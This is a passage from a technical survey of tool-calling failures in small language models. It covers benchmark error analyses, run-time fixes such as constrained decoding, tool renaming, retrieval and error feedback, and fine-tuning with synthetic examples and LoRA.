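Across all ten models, 1,093 of the 1,142 failures were calls made without their inputs. Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1 made 979 of these calls, and Qwen3 8B made only 6, so this is not a fault of small models in general.

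In one published trace, Qwen3 14B was searching for a destination. It decided on the user's preferences, called `Search_Location_Candidates`, and then called `Location_Refinement_Step2`, skipping the first refinement step, which produces the data the second needs. CostBench rejects such a call immediately. An ordinary harness might run it with a placeholder or an invented value, so some of the bad IDs in other benchmarks may come from calling tools in the wrong order.

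In CostBench, too, success falls faster with task length than the formula implies. GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence of tools in 95.5% of five-step tasks, which by the formula would mean about 93% of eight-step tasks, but it managed only 74.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 83.7% to 35.2%, and Qwen3 8B from 17.3% to 5.3%. This is probably because some tools combine several consecutive steps, so the number of possible routes grows from 15 at five steps to 127 at eight. These scores measure the ability to find the cheapest route more than the ability to finish. When Qwen3 8B reached the end of a task, its answer was right 83% of the time in the shorter tasks and 85% in the longer ones.

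### Stopping early, repeating calls and failing to recover

Early stopping accounted for 21.0% of GPT-4o's errors and 19.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on ComplexFuncBench. The benchmark's error messages may contribute. A call that breaks the schema gets a message describing the problem, but a valid call with a wrong value gets only a fixed, general error. Most of the errors are wrong values, so the models usually had little help in correcting them. Cheng and colleagues report that Qwen3 8B often stopped right after a call with a wrong argument.

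Models can also make the opposite mistake and continue after the task is done. In another CostBench trace, Qwen3 14B chose a shop in three calls. The third call combined two refinement steps and the final choice, but the model then called the separate tools for those three steps as well. Qian and colleagues attribute both this mistake and the calls without inputs to models losing track of what they have already done.

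Such redundant calls were rare in CostBench. Qwen3 14B made eight in 381 tasks, and Qwen3 8B made one. But the models are instructed to find the cheapest route, which probably discourages repetition. In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) list redundant calls among the most frequent errors of three OpenAI models whose runs they examined.

ParaRecover tests recovery directly. In each of its 10,626 cases, the model gets a half-finished plan that contains at least one error, together with the tools' replies, and has to explain the problem and revise the plan. Another language model scores the explanation and the revision, and it agreed exactly with human scores 81% of the time. These results, out of 100, are for cases in which errors had built up over several rounds:

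| Model | Task finished | Diagnosis | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 91.4 | 51.1 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92.1 | 68.7 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 53.7 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1 | 76.4 | 53.8 |

All four models finished more than 90% of tasks, but the small ones took many more rounds than necessary. One part of the revision score is the fewest rounds a task needs divided by the number the model took. On this measure, Qwen3 8B averaged 30 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 57.5. The completion rates may overstate the models' ability, because a language model simulates the tools and is allowed to make up realistic results.

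A case from the paper shows how a run becomes so long. A user wanted a layout for a 20-by-10-foot vegetable garden with five tomato beds. One call had an argument of the wrong type and returned nothing. Instead of correcting the argument and retrying, the agent attributed the failure to an earlier step and restarted the process, which led to further errors. The run took 18 rounds when six would have been enough.

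Guan and colleagues also compared how well GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash diagnosed different types of error. Both were worst at diagnosing redundant calls and did much better with missing or mistyped arguments. A mistyped argument usually produces an error message, but a redundant call returns a normal result, with no sign of a mistake.

### Passing values between calls or reading the request

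Researchers disagree about why arguments go wrong in these tasks. Basu and colleagues point to the links between calls, because the models they tested had trouble labelling results and passing the right field to later calls. *VAKRA* (2026), which combines tool calls with document search, found that 40–45% of large models' errors on multi-step questions came from mistakes in extracting answers or from values unsupported by the request or the results. The share rose to 70–75% when a document search came before a tool call.

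Cheng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for Qwen3 8B, that reading the user's request is harder than using earlier results. When the model chose the right function, its error rate was 14.7% for arguments from the request and 7.9% for arguments from earlier results.

The method may make passing values between calls look easier than it is. Arguments that depend on earlier calls come later in a task, so only runs that have not already broken down reach them, and those are probably the easier ones. Exact match also counts harmless variants such as "NY" as errors, and these can occur in values taken from the request but not in a search key copied from an earlier call.

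NESTFUL has the opposite bias. The model cannot see any results, so the test measures whether it can write a correct reference in an unfamiliar notation, not whether it can copy a value from a result. In Popescu and colleagues' test, Qwen3 8B scored 0.98 out of 1 for choosing functions and 0.77 for their arguments. That suggests the arguments are the weak point, but the argument score covers numbers from the question as well as references to earlier calls.

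How researchers count errors can even produce a third answer. *ToolWeaver* (2026) labels only the first error in each run, in tests with about 47,000 tools. The first error was choosing the wrong tool in 71% of failures on the simplest tasks and 95% on the most complex. Wrong arguments fell to 4.9%, but the paper calls that drop artificial, because the models rarely chose the right tool and so rarely got as far as the arguments.

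Some arguments depend on both the request and an earlier result, and Zhong and colleagues' models got these wrong most often. To find hotels with a pool and free wifi, a model has to look up the site's codes for those features and pick the two that match the user's words. The car-rental task is a milder case, because the vehicle id comes from the search results but the request for the "first available" car determines which id is right. A model that copies the second car's id may have misread the request or the results, and a count of errors by source would include either mistake as a failure to pass a value.

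The strongest evidence that passing values between calls is hard in itself comes from Maekawa and colleagues' chains of invented functions, in which large models often used wrong or outdated results. For small models, the most direct evidence is Cheng and colleagues' comparison, which covers only one model on one travel site. A cleaner test would run each task twice, once as normal and once with the vehicle id and search key already in the user's request. Comparing success on the final call would show how much the model's performance drops when it has to find those values itself.

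## Fixes at run time, without retraining the model

A developer can remove one source of error without changing the model's parameters by copying the vehicle id into the user's request. Other run-time fixes work on any request. The software around the model can block malformed output as the model writes it, present the tools in a form the model handles better, or check each call and return an error message that helps the model with its next attempt.

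### Blocking malformed output

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the pick:

1. Before the model starts writing, the software translates the tool schemas into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every valid call and nothing else.
2. It turns the grammar into a state machine, which records, for each position in a call, what may come next. Directly after `{`, for example, only a quotation mark may follow.
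3. After each token, it looks up the current position and finds the set *A* of tokens that could continue a valid call.
4. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.

If *p*(*t*) is the model's own probability for token *t*, the filtered probability is:

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / (sum of *p* over all tokens in *A*) if *t* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise

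Suppose a model with the three car-rental tools has written `{"name": "` and is about to choose a tool. These probabilities are invented for the example:

| Next token | Model's probability | Could it continue a valid call? | Probability after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Find` | 0.55 | no | 0 |
| `Search` | 0.30 | yes | 0.86 |
| `Get` | 0.05 | yes | 0.14 |
| anything else | 0.10 | no | 0 |

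Without the filter, the model would probably have called the nonexistent `Find_Cars`, and the harness would have rejected the call. With it, the model probably writes `Search`, and `_Car_` has to follow because both search tools continue that way. If the model then gives `Rentals` a probability of 0.6 and `Location` 0.2, the filter turns these into 0.75 and 0.25. The likely result is a call to `Search_Car_Rentals`, a real tool that the model should not call yet because it has no coordinates. The schema requires a latitude, so the model has to write some number, and the call runs with a made-up location.

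Constrained decoding guarantees that a finished call names a listed tool and has every required argument in the declared type. It doesn't check whether the tool is the right one, whether the values are correct, or whether the model should be calling a tool at all, so a placeholder such as "vehicle_id_here" still passes. A harness could tighten the grammar after each search to allow only the returned vehicle ids, which would rule out the placeholder, but the model could still choose the wrong car from the results.

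Lee and colleagues tested a simple version of the filter that limited the tool name to the names on the list, plus "None". On RoTBench, a set of 105 requests with 568 tools in total, the filter raised the share of correct tool choices from 12.4% to 65.7% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 49.5% to 78.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had made fewer format errors, gained about 7 points each. The filter barely changed how often Llama 3.1 8B's arguments were correct (17.1% of cases without it and 16.2% with it).

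The filter had mixed effects on how often models recognised MetaTool questions that no available tool could answer. Qwen2.5 3B's rate fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, while Llama 3.2 3B's rose from 43.6% to 72.3%. Lee and colleagues suspect that a fixed list of names makes a model more likely to choose one of them, but given the Llama result, this effect can't be equally strong in every model.

### When the filter blocks the call itself

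Many agents have to give their final answer in a fixed JSON format so that other software can read it. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes an agent for foreign-trade enquiries that stopped using its tools when its developers switched on such a format. It was supposed to look up the buyer and the product standards first, but it filled in the answer without looking anything up.

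To isolate the cause, Li and colleagues gave six open-weight models and one closed model, GPT-5.4-mini, an enquiry from a lighting importer and two search tools. They ran each model five times with only the tools, five times with only the answer format, and five times with both. The open-weight models were gpt-oss 20B, Qwen3.6 35B, Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion parameters), and three Qwen models of 122 to 397 billion parameters. All six called a tool in every run with only the tools, but none did in any run once the answer format was added. GPT-5.4-mini called its tools with or without the answer format.

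The answers still matched the format. gpt-oss 20B tended to leave fields empty, and Qwen3.5 122B filled one with "Simulated Web Search Results". In some answers, a model set the `need_search` field to true but made no search.

Li and colleagues traced the cause to the code of SGLang, one of the two serving programs they used. SGLang had turned the answer format into a grammar and applied it from the first token. A Qwen model opens a tool call with a tag that begins with an angle bracket, but a JSON answer has to begin with a brace, so the grammar gave the tag a probability of zero. An angle bracket can appear in valid JSON inside a quoted string, so Li and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they write that it can't appear anywhere. Their conclusion still holds because a tag inside a string is not a tool call.

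This also explains why nothing they did to the model helped. The tool-call rate stayed at zero with stronger instructions, with the setting meant to force a tool call, after fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples, and after training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Training changes the model's scores, but the filter then overrides them. Li and colleagues also suggest that models may prioritize the answer format over taking action, but the filter is enough to explain the missing calls.

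Li and colleagues tested most of the models with one prompt, repeated five times. They sent Qwen3.6 35B more than 200 other requests and got the same result, and the mechanism they found in the code makes chance an unlikely explanation. None of the models was small, but the fault lies in the serving software, so a small model with the same call format and settings should fail in the same way.

Li and colleagues fix this by running the model twice. In the first pass, the tools are on and the answer format is not enforced, so the model can search as often as it needs. In the second, the tools are off, the format is enforced, and the model writes its answer from the collected results. In the trade agent, this raised the share of successful sessions from 0% to 100%, with five to eight tool calls in each. It requires an extra model call and a second reading of the whole context. They also propose,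 but didn't build, a grammar that accepts either a tool call or a final answer, which would avoid the second pass.

### Asking for calls in ordinary text

If strict formats cause trouble, a developer can bypass the model's dedicated tool-calling interface. In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) had models choose tools in plain language instead of JSON, in a step separate from the reply to the user. Across 6,400 trials with ten models on customer-service and mental-health tasks, this raised accuracy by 18.4 percentage points, with the largest gains in open-weight models.

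Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, make a similar case for models of 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. Their small model does nothing except choose tools, and a separate model writes the reply to the user. An ordinary system prompt lists the tools, and the small model answers with a JSON list of calls, as it would answer any other instruction. These are average scores, in percent, on BFCL questions written by the benchmark's makers and on questions contributed by users:

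| Model | Makers' questions, native tool channel | Makers' questions, ordinary prompt | Users' questions, native tool channel | Users' questions, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 71.8 | 76.5 | 53.0 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 83.0 | 84.0 | 74.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 88.6 | 94.1 | 81.5 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8 | 94.9 | 75.5 | 83.3 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 9.5 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 44.3 |

On the makers' questions, the gain comes mostly from one of the four categories, where there is one tool and one call to make. Qwen3 4B scored 96.0% there with the ordinary prompt and 75.3% with the native channel. In the other three categories, the two methods were within one point of each other. The ordinary prompt also tells the model to copy the format of the example values in each tool's description, so that it writes "Paris, France" where the example has a city and a country. Taheri and colleagues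 added such hints after studying the models' errors on BFCL itself. That instruction may account for much of the gain, and a developer could add it to a native set-up too. The paper also compares Qwen3 4B with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which score about 73% in the same category without the hint.

Phi-4 Mini's native score was 0% in three of the four categories of makers' questions. Such complete failure suggests a mismatch between template and parser, like the one Wang and Sang found in Qwen2.5-Coder, more than a limit of the model. An ordinary prompt is a reasonable way around such a mismatch.

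Taheri and colleagues also conclude that models that write out their reasoning survive compression to 4 bits much better than others, but one of their comparisons doesn't support this. They report that compression lowered Gemma 3 12B's score from 91.3% to 69.0%. Their detailed results have no compressed score for one of the four categories, and the average comes to 69.0% only if that score counts as zero. In the other three categories, the compressed model did about as well as the original. The same is true of the smaller Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini. The result for Qwen3 4B is sound. It got 93.5% of its answers right at 4 bits, compared with 94.1% before, while its memory use fell from 8 gigabytes to 2.5.

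### Giving tools the names a model expects

Lee and colleagues adapt the schema instead of the model. To find a name for a tool, they give its description to the model that will use it and ask for a name 32 times, with some randomness. They then count, for each suggestion *sᵢ*, how many of the others have nearly the same spelling:

*φ*(*sᵢ*) = the number of other suggestions *sⱼ* with *d*(*sᵢ*, *sⱼ*) ≤ 0.2 × *ℓ*

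Here *d* is the number of single-character changes that turn one name into the other, and *ℓ* is the length of the longest suggestion. The method picks the name with the highest count, on the theory that a model repeats the patterns that were most common in its training data.

Suppose the model reads the description of `Search_Car_Rentals` and suggests `search_cars` twice and `search_car`, `find_rentals` and `car_hire_list` once each. The longest name has 13 characters, and names within a fifth of that length, or 2.6 character changes, of each other count as near copies. The first three suggestions each have two near copies, and the other two have none. To break the tie, the method picks the name closest to the one the model writes with randomness turned off, here perhaps `search_cars`. The harness shows the model the new name and translates it back before running the call. Lee and colleagues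 rename arguments in the same way. The procedure took 8 to 16 seconds for each set of tools, and a developer has to run it only once per model.

Their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, compare this method with simpler ways of choosing names. Two annotators with a background in software engineering supplied the "people's names".

| Task | Original names | People's names | Model's most frequent suggestion | Lee and colleagues' method |
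|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool: choose among similar tools | 61.5 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 70.4 |
| MetaTool: see that no tool fits | 53.5 | 63.5 | 66.4 | 66.0 |
| MetaTool: choose several tools | 78.7 | 86.5 | 85.7 | 88.3 |
| RoTBench: choose a tool | 58.1 | not tested | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| RoTBench: identify its arguments | 17.1 | not tested | 18.1 | 18.1 |

Renaming helped this model choose tools, but counting near copies added little. Clear names chosen by people and the model's most frequent suggestion both worked nearly as well. The arguments the model passed to the tools barely improved. The method also helped some models less, and Qwen2.5 3B got slightly worse at choosing several tools, falling from 75.1% to 72.6%.

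Better names also had a small effect on whole tasks. In the shop scenarios of τ-bench, Llama 3.1 8B completed 11.1% of tasks with the new names and 9.7% with the old ones, averaged over five runs. Combining renaming with the filter on tool names can be worse than using either alone. On RoTBench, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool 68.6% of the time with renaming, 64.8% with the filter, and 63.8% with both.

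### Showing the model fewer tools

Renaming doesn't shorten the list, and an agent connected to several services may have hundreds of tools. In tool retrieval, the harness searches the tool descriptions for the closest matches to each request and puts only those tools in the prompt. The search can look for shared words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

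Caldeira (2026), in *Improve SLM tool calling without post-training*, tested this in September with 443 tools collected from BFCL. The 200 test requests came from the same benchmark. Each model saw either all 443 tools or the ten that the search had found, and made one attempt to name the right one. The percentages are the share of right names:

| Model | All 443 tools | Ten retrieved tools | Gain in points |
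|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.5 | 84.5 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 92.0 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0 | 87.0 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0 | 91.0 | 12 |

The full list took up about 60,000 tokens and the short list about 1,400. With the full list, the two small Llama models usually failed to produce a valid call, while Qwen2.5 7B usually called the wrong tool.

The test gives good evidence that a very long tool list can severely impair a small model's ability to choose tools, and that a short list restores most of that ability. It gives weaker evidence for Caldeira's headline claim that an 8-billion-parameter model can beat one with 70 billion, because that comparison gave the small model ten tools and the large one 443. When both had ten tools, they differed by one percentage point, or two requests.

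The test also made the search easier because BFCL's tool names and descriptions often share words with the requests. For example, a request about prices at Whole Foods needs `whole_foods.check_price`. Caldeira expects a company's tools, with names like `sync_records`, to be harder to find. Retrieval did little to improve arguments, and the test never ran a tool. The test also used only single calls. When calls depend on each other, a search on the request might miss a tool needed for an intermediate step. A user who asks what a rental car costs never mentions looking up coordinates, so the search might leave out `Search_Car_Location`. The harness would have to search again at each step or retrieve related tools as a group.

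### Errors that help with the next attempt

How much an error message helps a model to correct its call depends on what the message contains.

In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues tested the agent in a database program that they help develop. They ran it 8,199 times with 39 open-weight models and one hosted model, and the server rejected 14,008 tool calls. About three quarters of the 2,100 failed runs that they could assign to a model had successfully started a tool at least once. In the largest group, 36% of the failures, the model used the tools within the time limit but never got its final report accepted.

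The server caused some of the failures. It required a field in one tool, rejected the same field in a related tool, and then failed the run because the field was missing. The developers didn't notice for ten days because their logs recorded the reason for each rejection but not the arguments the model had sent. Once they recorded the arguments, they found five such defects. Five changes to the server, with the same models and prompts, raised six models' scores by 6 to 21 points out of 30.

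Excessive memory use can also make a model look weak. With no limit on context length, a model with a 7.1-gigabyte file used 51 gigabytes of memory on a computer with 64. The computer slowed down so much that, in an ordinary log, the runs looked like a model timing out.

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, measured which parts of an error message matter. They used 50 small text games, in which a model had to plan up to four commands to reach a goal. If a command was invalid, the model got an error and could revise the plan, with four attempts in all. This is how many of the 50 games each model won:

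| What the error contained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
|---|---|---|
| A general rejection with the command's position | 8 | 14 |
| The position and text of the failed command | 9 | 18 |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in prose | 29 | 35 |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in JSON | 29 | 36 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the list of valid commands. JSON and prose worked equally well. Without the list, raising the number of attempts from four to eight didn't help Llama 3.1 8B, which won two games in a subset of 15 either way.

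Text games make this method look better than it is, because the list of valid commands may include the winning one. In one game, the model planned to open a chest that was already open, and the error listed the command for taking the object out of it. If a model calls `Find_Cars`, which doesn't exist, the harness can similarly list the three real tools. If the model invents a vehicle id, the harness can list valid ids only if it kept them from the earlier search.

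Giving a model help with its tools too early can also cause errors. *Teaching local models to call tools they were not trained for* (Gubsky, 2026) describes adding a tool guide to an agent platform's system prompt. The guide sat between tags that mark a tool's result, and a local model copied those tags around its own call, so the parser couldn't find the call. Pointing to a help page in each error message worked better, but many small models ignored the pointer. The version that worked put the schema and one correct example in the error message and kept the failed call and the help together in the context. Two models then completed all ten test tasks, but one was a hosted model and the other had 35 billion parameters.

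Keeping the failed call in the context has a cost for very small models. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models of 0.135 to 1.7 billion parameters and compared the probability of a failed call before and after the call and its error entered the context:

*G* = log *P*(failed call | context before) − log *P*(failed call | context with the call and its error)

A useful error should make the model less likely to write the same call again, which would make *G* positive. *G* was negative for all six models. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always took their most likely token, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, though they never wrote it before the failure. The rate ranged from 0% for Llama 3.2 1B to 43% for the smallest model.

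Gumaan then replaced the error with a neutral message that didn't mention success or failure. The model was still almost as likely to repeat the failed call, so about 83% of the effect came from having the call's text in the context. Models copy recent text in their context, and the error message has too little influence to prevent this.

This explains why some common remedies fail. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not remove the effect. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats, because it put the model back in the context that had produced the mistake. Two other changes worked. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. The other change uses the filter from constrained decoding to block the last token when the model is about to complete a call that has already failed.

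Gumaan found that the effect weakened with size within each model family, but warns against extending the trend to models of 8 billion parameters or more. Ray and Goyal included the rejected plan in retries, yet Llama 3.1 8B still won many more games when the error listed the alternatives. At that size, useful information seems able to outweigh the tendency to copy.

A schema check can't catch a wrong value in a call that fits the schema. *Gecko* (2026) goes further by simulating the tools, so a model can see the likely effects of its calls and revise them. In 28 BFCL conversations that failed without this feedback and succeeded with it, the most common corrections were to incomplete plans, wrong tools and wrong arguments. Because these are all successes, they don't show how often the method works.

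Some packages combine several of these fixes, and their developers report very large gains. Forge, an open-source package, recovers calls written as ordinary text, prompts the model to retry and can enforce required steps. In the launch post, *Show HN*, Zambelli reports that an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on multi-step tasks about 53% of the time without Forge and 99% with it. The documentation of *forge* later reported a rise from single digits to 84% on a new set of 26 scenarios. Because the score without Forge changed so much between the two sets of tests, neither result is much use for predicting performance on other tasks.

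### Which failures each fix can reach

| Failure | Fixes that can reach it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The parser can't read the call | Constrained decoding with the matching format, calls in ordinary text, recovery of calls from the reply | The call may be a bad one. |
| The tool doesn't exist | Constrained decoding, better names, a shorter list, an error that lists the real tools | The model may pick the wrong real tool. |
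| An argument is missing or has the wrong type | Constrained decoding, an error with the schema and an example | The model may fill the gap with an invented value. |
| The model picks the wrong real tool | Better names, a shorter list | The search may leave out a tool that a later step needs. |
| The value is a placeholder or an invented id | An error from the tool, a grammar that accepts only ids from earlier results | The model may pick the wrong id from the list. |
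| The value is wrong but plausible | Sometimes a simulation of the tool | Most such calls run without an error. |
| The model makes no call | Two passes, if an answer format blocks the call; a setting that forces a call | The model may call a tool when it shouldn't. |
| The model repeats a failed call | A description in place of the failed call, a block on the exact text | The model may write a different wrong call. |
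| The model stops early | A harness that requires the remaining steps | The developer has to know the steps in advance. |

Prompts can also fix a few of these failures, but Karmakar and Chatterjee's instruction to submit the answer, which fixed one model, did not help four others.

The easiest place to start is the software itself. Bozoğlan and colleagues' server and Li and colleagues' answer format both made working models look incapable, and training would not have fixed either. After that, run-time fixes work best on mistakes that a program can recognise without knowing the right answer. Copying the second car's vehicle id is not one of these, because it raises no error. To catch it, a harness needs a second source of information about the right value, so Yu and colleagues looked for one in the model's activations.

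## Supervised fine-tuning on example tool calls

Unlike run-time fixes, which work around a model's tendencies, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is meant to change them by training the model on thousands of requests paired with the correct tool calls.

### One training example and its loss

Here is a simplified training example from the car-rental task. A real one would list several tools, so the model would also have to choose between them.

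```json
{
  "tools": [
    {
      "name": "Search_Car_Location",
      "description": "Find the coordinates of a pick-up point.",
      "parameters": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "query": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the place"}
        },
        "required": ["query"]
      }
    }
  ],
  "request": "Find me a rental car at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport.",
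  "correct_call": {
    "name": "Search_Car_Location",
    "arguments": {"query": "Paris Charles de Gaulle airport"}
  }
}
```

The chat template turns this record into a single string, as it would in use, with the correct call at the end. At each position in the call, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the parameters to raise those probabilities. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce:

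*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | all tokens before *xᵢ*)

The sum covers only the *N* tokens that the model should write, which are the call and the marker that ends it. The schemas and the request affect the probabilities, but the model is not trained to predict them. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) chose this loss in *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* because their schemas alone take up several hundred tokens, so a loss over every token would mostly train the model to predict the list of tools.

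In the earlier example, the model had written `{"name": "` and gave `Find` a probability of 0.55 and `Search` 0.30. The correct token is `Search`, so this position adds −log 0.30, or about 1.20, to the sum. Once training has raised the probability of `Search` to 0.95, the position adds only 0.05. Constrained decoding has to block `Find` every time, whereas a trained model rarely generates it.

### LoRA

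Training every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model takes several times the memory needed to run it, because the software stores extra numbers for each parameter it adjusts. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights fixed. For a matrix of weights *W*, it trains two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*, and the model then uses:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) × *B* × *A*

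For a matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns, *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns. The rank *r* sets how many numbers training can adjust, and *α* scales the change. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins. One matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, *A* and *B* together have 65,536 weights, which is 256 times fewer.

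Very small models don't need LoRA. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee trained all 270 million parameters of FunctionGemma, Google's small function-calling model, on a single processor.

### Making and checking the examples

A stronger model, the teacher, usually writes these examples, producing both the requests and the calls from the tool schemas. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang et al., 2023) used ChatGPT to do this for 16,464 functions from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. ChatGPT searched for a series of calls that solved each request, and the 126,486 successful examples became ToolBench, the data set used to train ToolLLaMA.

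Teachers make mistakes, and a model trained on the mistakes learns them. Developers have since added checks and widened what the examples cover, and each technique targets a particular failure:

| Technique | Failure it targets | Effect on the car-rental examples |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | Calls that break the schema | Drops a search with no pick-up date |
| Execution check | Calls that fail when they run | Drops a `Get_Packages` call with an id that the site rejects |
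| Meaning check | Valid calls that do the wrong thing | Drops an example that prices the second car, not the first |
| Wide range of tools | Habits tied to a few familiar tools | Adds invented tools for hiring vans, boats or bicycles |
| Function masking | Invented tool names | Replaces `Search_Car_Rentals` with a random string |
| Placeholder filter | Placeholders and invented values | Drops a conversation that contains "vehicle_id_here" |
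| Source labels | Wrong values in dependent calls | Makes the vehicle id come from the search results |
| Varied wording and values | Failures on unusual requests | Adds casual phrasing and lesser-known airports |

APIGen, which Salesforce published in 2024, applies the first three checks in order. Software can do the first two, but the third needs a language model to judge whether the call and its result fit the request. APIGen's public data set has about 60,000 examples. ToolACE, also from 2024, invents its tools, so the teacher isn't limited to functions that already exist. It also includes requests that need no call and requests that need several calls in a row.

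Hammer, another 2024 project, introduced function masking, which replaces tool names such as `Search_Car_Rentals` in the schema with random strings during training. The model can then find the right tool only by reading its description, and producing a familiar name like `Find_Cars` never lowers the loss. This directly addresses the weakness Liu and colleagues measured when replacing tool names with codes halved Qwen2.5 7B's score. But masking does not teach the model how to handle missing values.

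### Teaching where values come from

Work from 2026 focuses more on arguments. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM describe one method, DiGiT-TC, in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*. The teacher first writes a chain of calls, with references in place of values that an earlier call will return. It then writes a request that mentions only some of the calls. For example, a user might ask for a cinema ticket without saying that the assistant must look up the showtimes first. To check the request, a model tries to reconstruct the calls from the request alone, and the software discards the example if important calls are missing.

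The teacher then makes up results for the tools, and the software copies the values into later calls. Finally, a judge model discards any conversation with placeholders or invented arguments. This filter keeps bad examples out of training, but nobody knows how much it helps, because Crouse and colleagues applied it to every version of the data they compared. They tested other parts of the method with 2,000 examples each. The full method scored 28.5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, compared with 24.5% without the unmentioned calls and 23.8% without the examples of errors and clarifying questions. The full set of 5,000 conversations cost about $75 to generate.

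SAP's planning model first labels each required argument with the source its value must come from. A second model fills in the value and runs the call immediately. If the call fails, the software retries only that call. SAP generates the user's messages only after all the calls have worked. Tian and colleagues also make harder versions of some conversations. In one kind, the user leaves out a value and supplies it in the next message after the assistant asks. In the other, a tool the task needs is missing at first.

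Labels matter because generated conversations can pass the checks without including the hard cases. When Tian and colleagues left the labels out, 92% of the conversations passed, compared with 89% with labels, but no argument came from the result of an earlier call. A model trained on such data would get no practice at copying a value, such as a vehicle id, from one call's result into a later call.

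These are the scores on BFCL's multi-turn tasks before and after training, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Missing tool | Missing value | Long context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 26.5 | 21.0 | 15.5 | 25.5 | 22.1 |
| with SAP data | 38.0 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 36.0 | 30.4 |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 28.5 | 19.5 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| with DiGiT-TC data | 39.5 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 32.5 | 26.6 |
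| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.5 | 14.5 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| with DiGiT-TC data | 37.0 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 17.5 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| with DiGiT-TC data | 43.5 | 27.5 | 30.5 | 40.5 | 35.5 |

Every model improved on average, and the older ones improved most. Without the source labels, the model trained on SAP data averaged only 24.0%, so most of its gain depended on them. But Tian and colleagues generated their 9,000 conversations with the same tools and simulators that BFCL and τ²-bench use. Although they created new tasks and copied no test questions, the model had already practised on the tools it was tested with. DiGiT-TC took its tools from another group's training data, so familiarity with the tools probably explains less of its gains. It also helped less evenly. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.1% to 14.7% on τ-bench's shop tasks but fell from 26% to 23% on the airline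 tasks.

*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the examples vary and finds that most currency arguments in ToolACE's data are US dollars. A model trained on such data may handle rarer values poorly. The paper's method generates several candidates for each value and each request, scores how much each would add to the set's variety, and keeps the best that pass a correctness check. Each example also lists tools that closely resemble the right one, so that the model has to tell them apart.

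They then used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on 1,793 of these examples and, separately, on samples of the same size from ToolACE and APIGen. These are the scores on BFCL's single-turn questions, in percent:

| Type of question | No extra training | ToolACE data | APIGen data | Varied data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool, one call | 50.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 82.0 |
| One tool, several calls | 48.5 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 82.0 |
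| Several tools, one call | 53.0 | 79.0 | 82.0 | 91.0 |
| Several tools, several calls | 34.5 | 55.0 | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| No tool fits | 1.3 | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.9 |
| All questions | 38.3 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 85.2 |

Training on fewer than 2,000 examples from any of the three sources doubled the score, and the extra variety added 7 to 8 points. The comparison provides little evidence about the full ToolACE and APIGen sets, which are many times larger.

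### Models of 4 billion parameters and below

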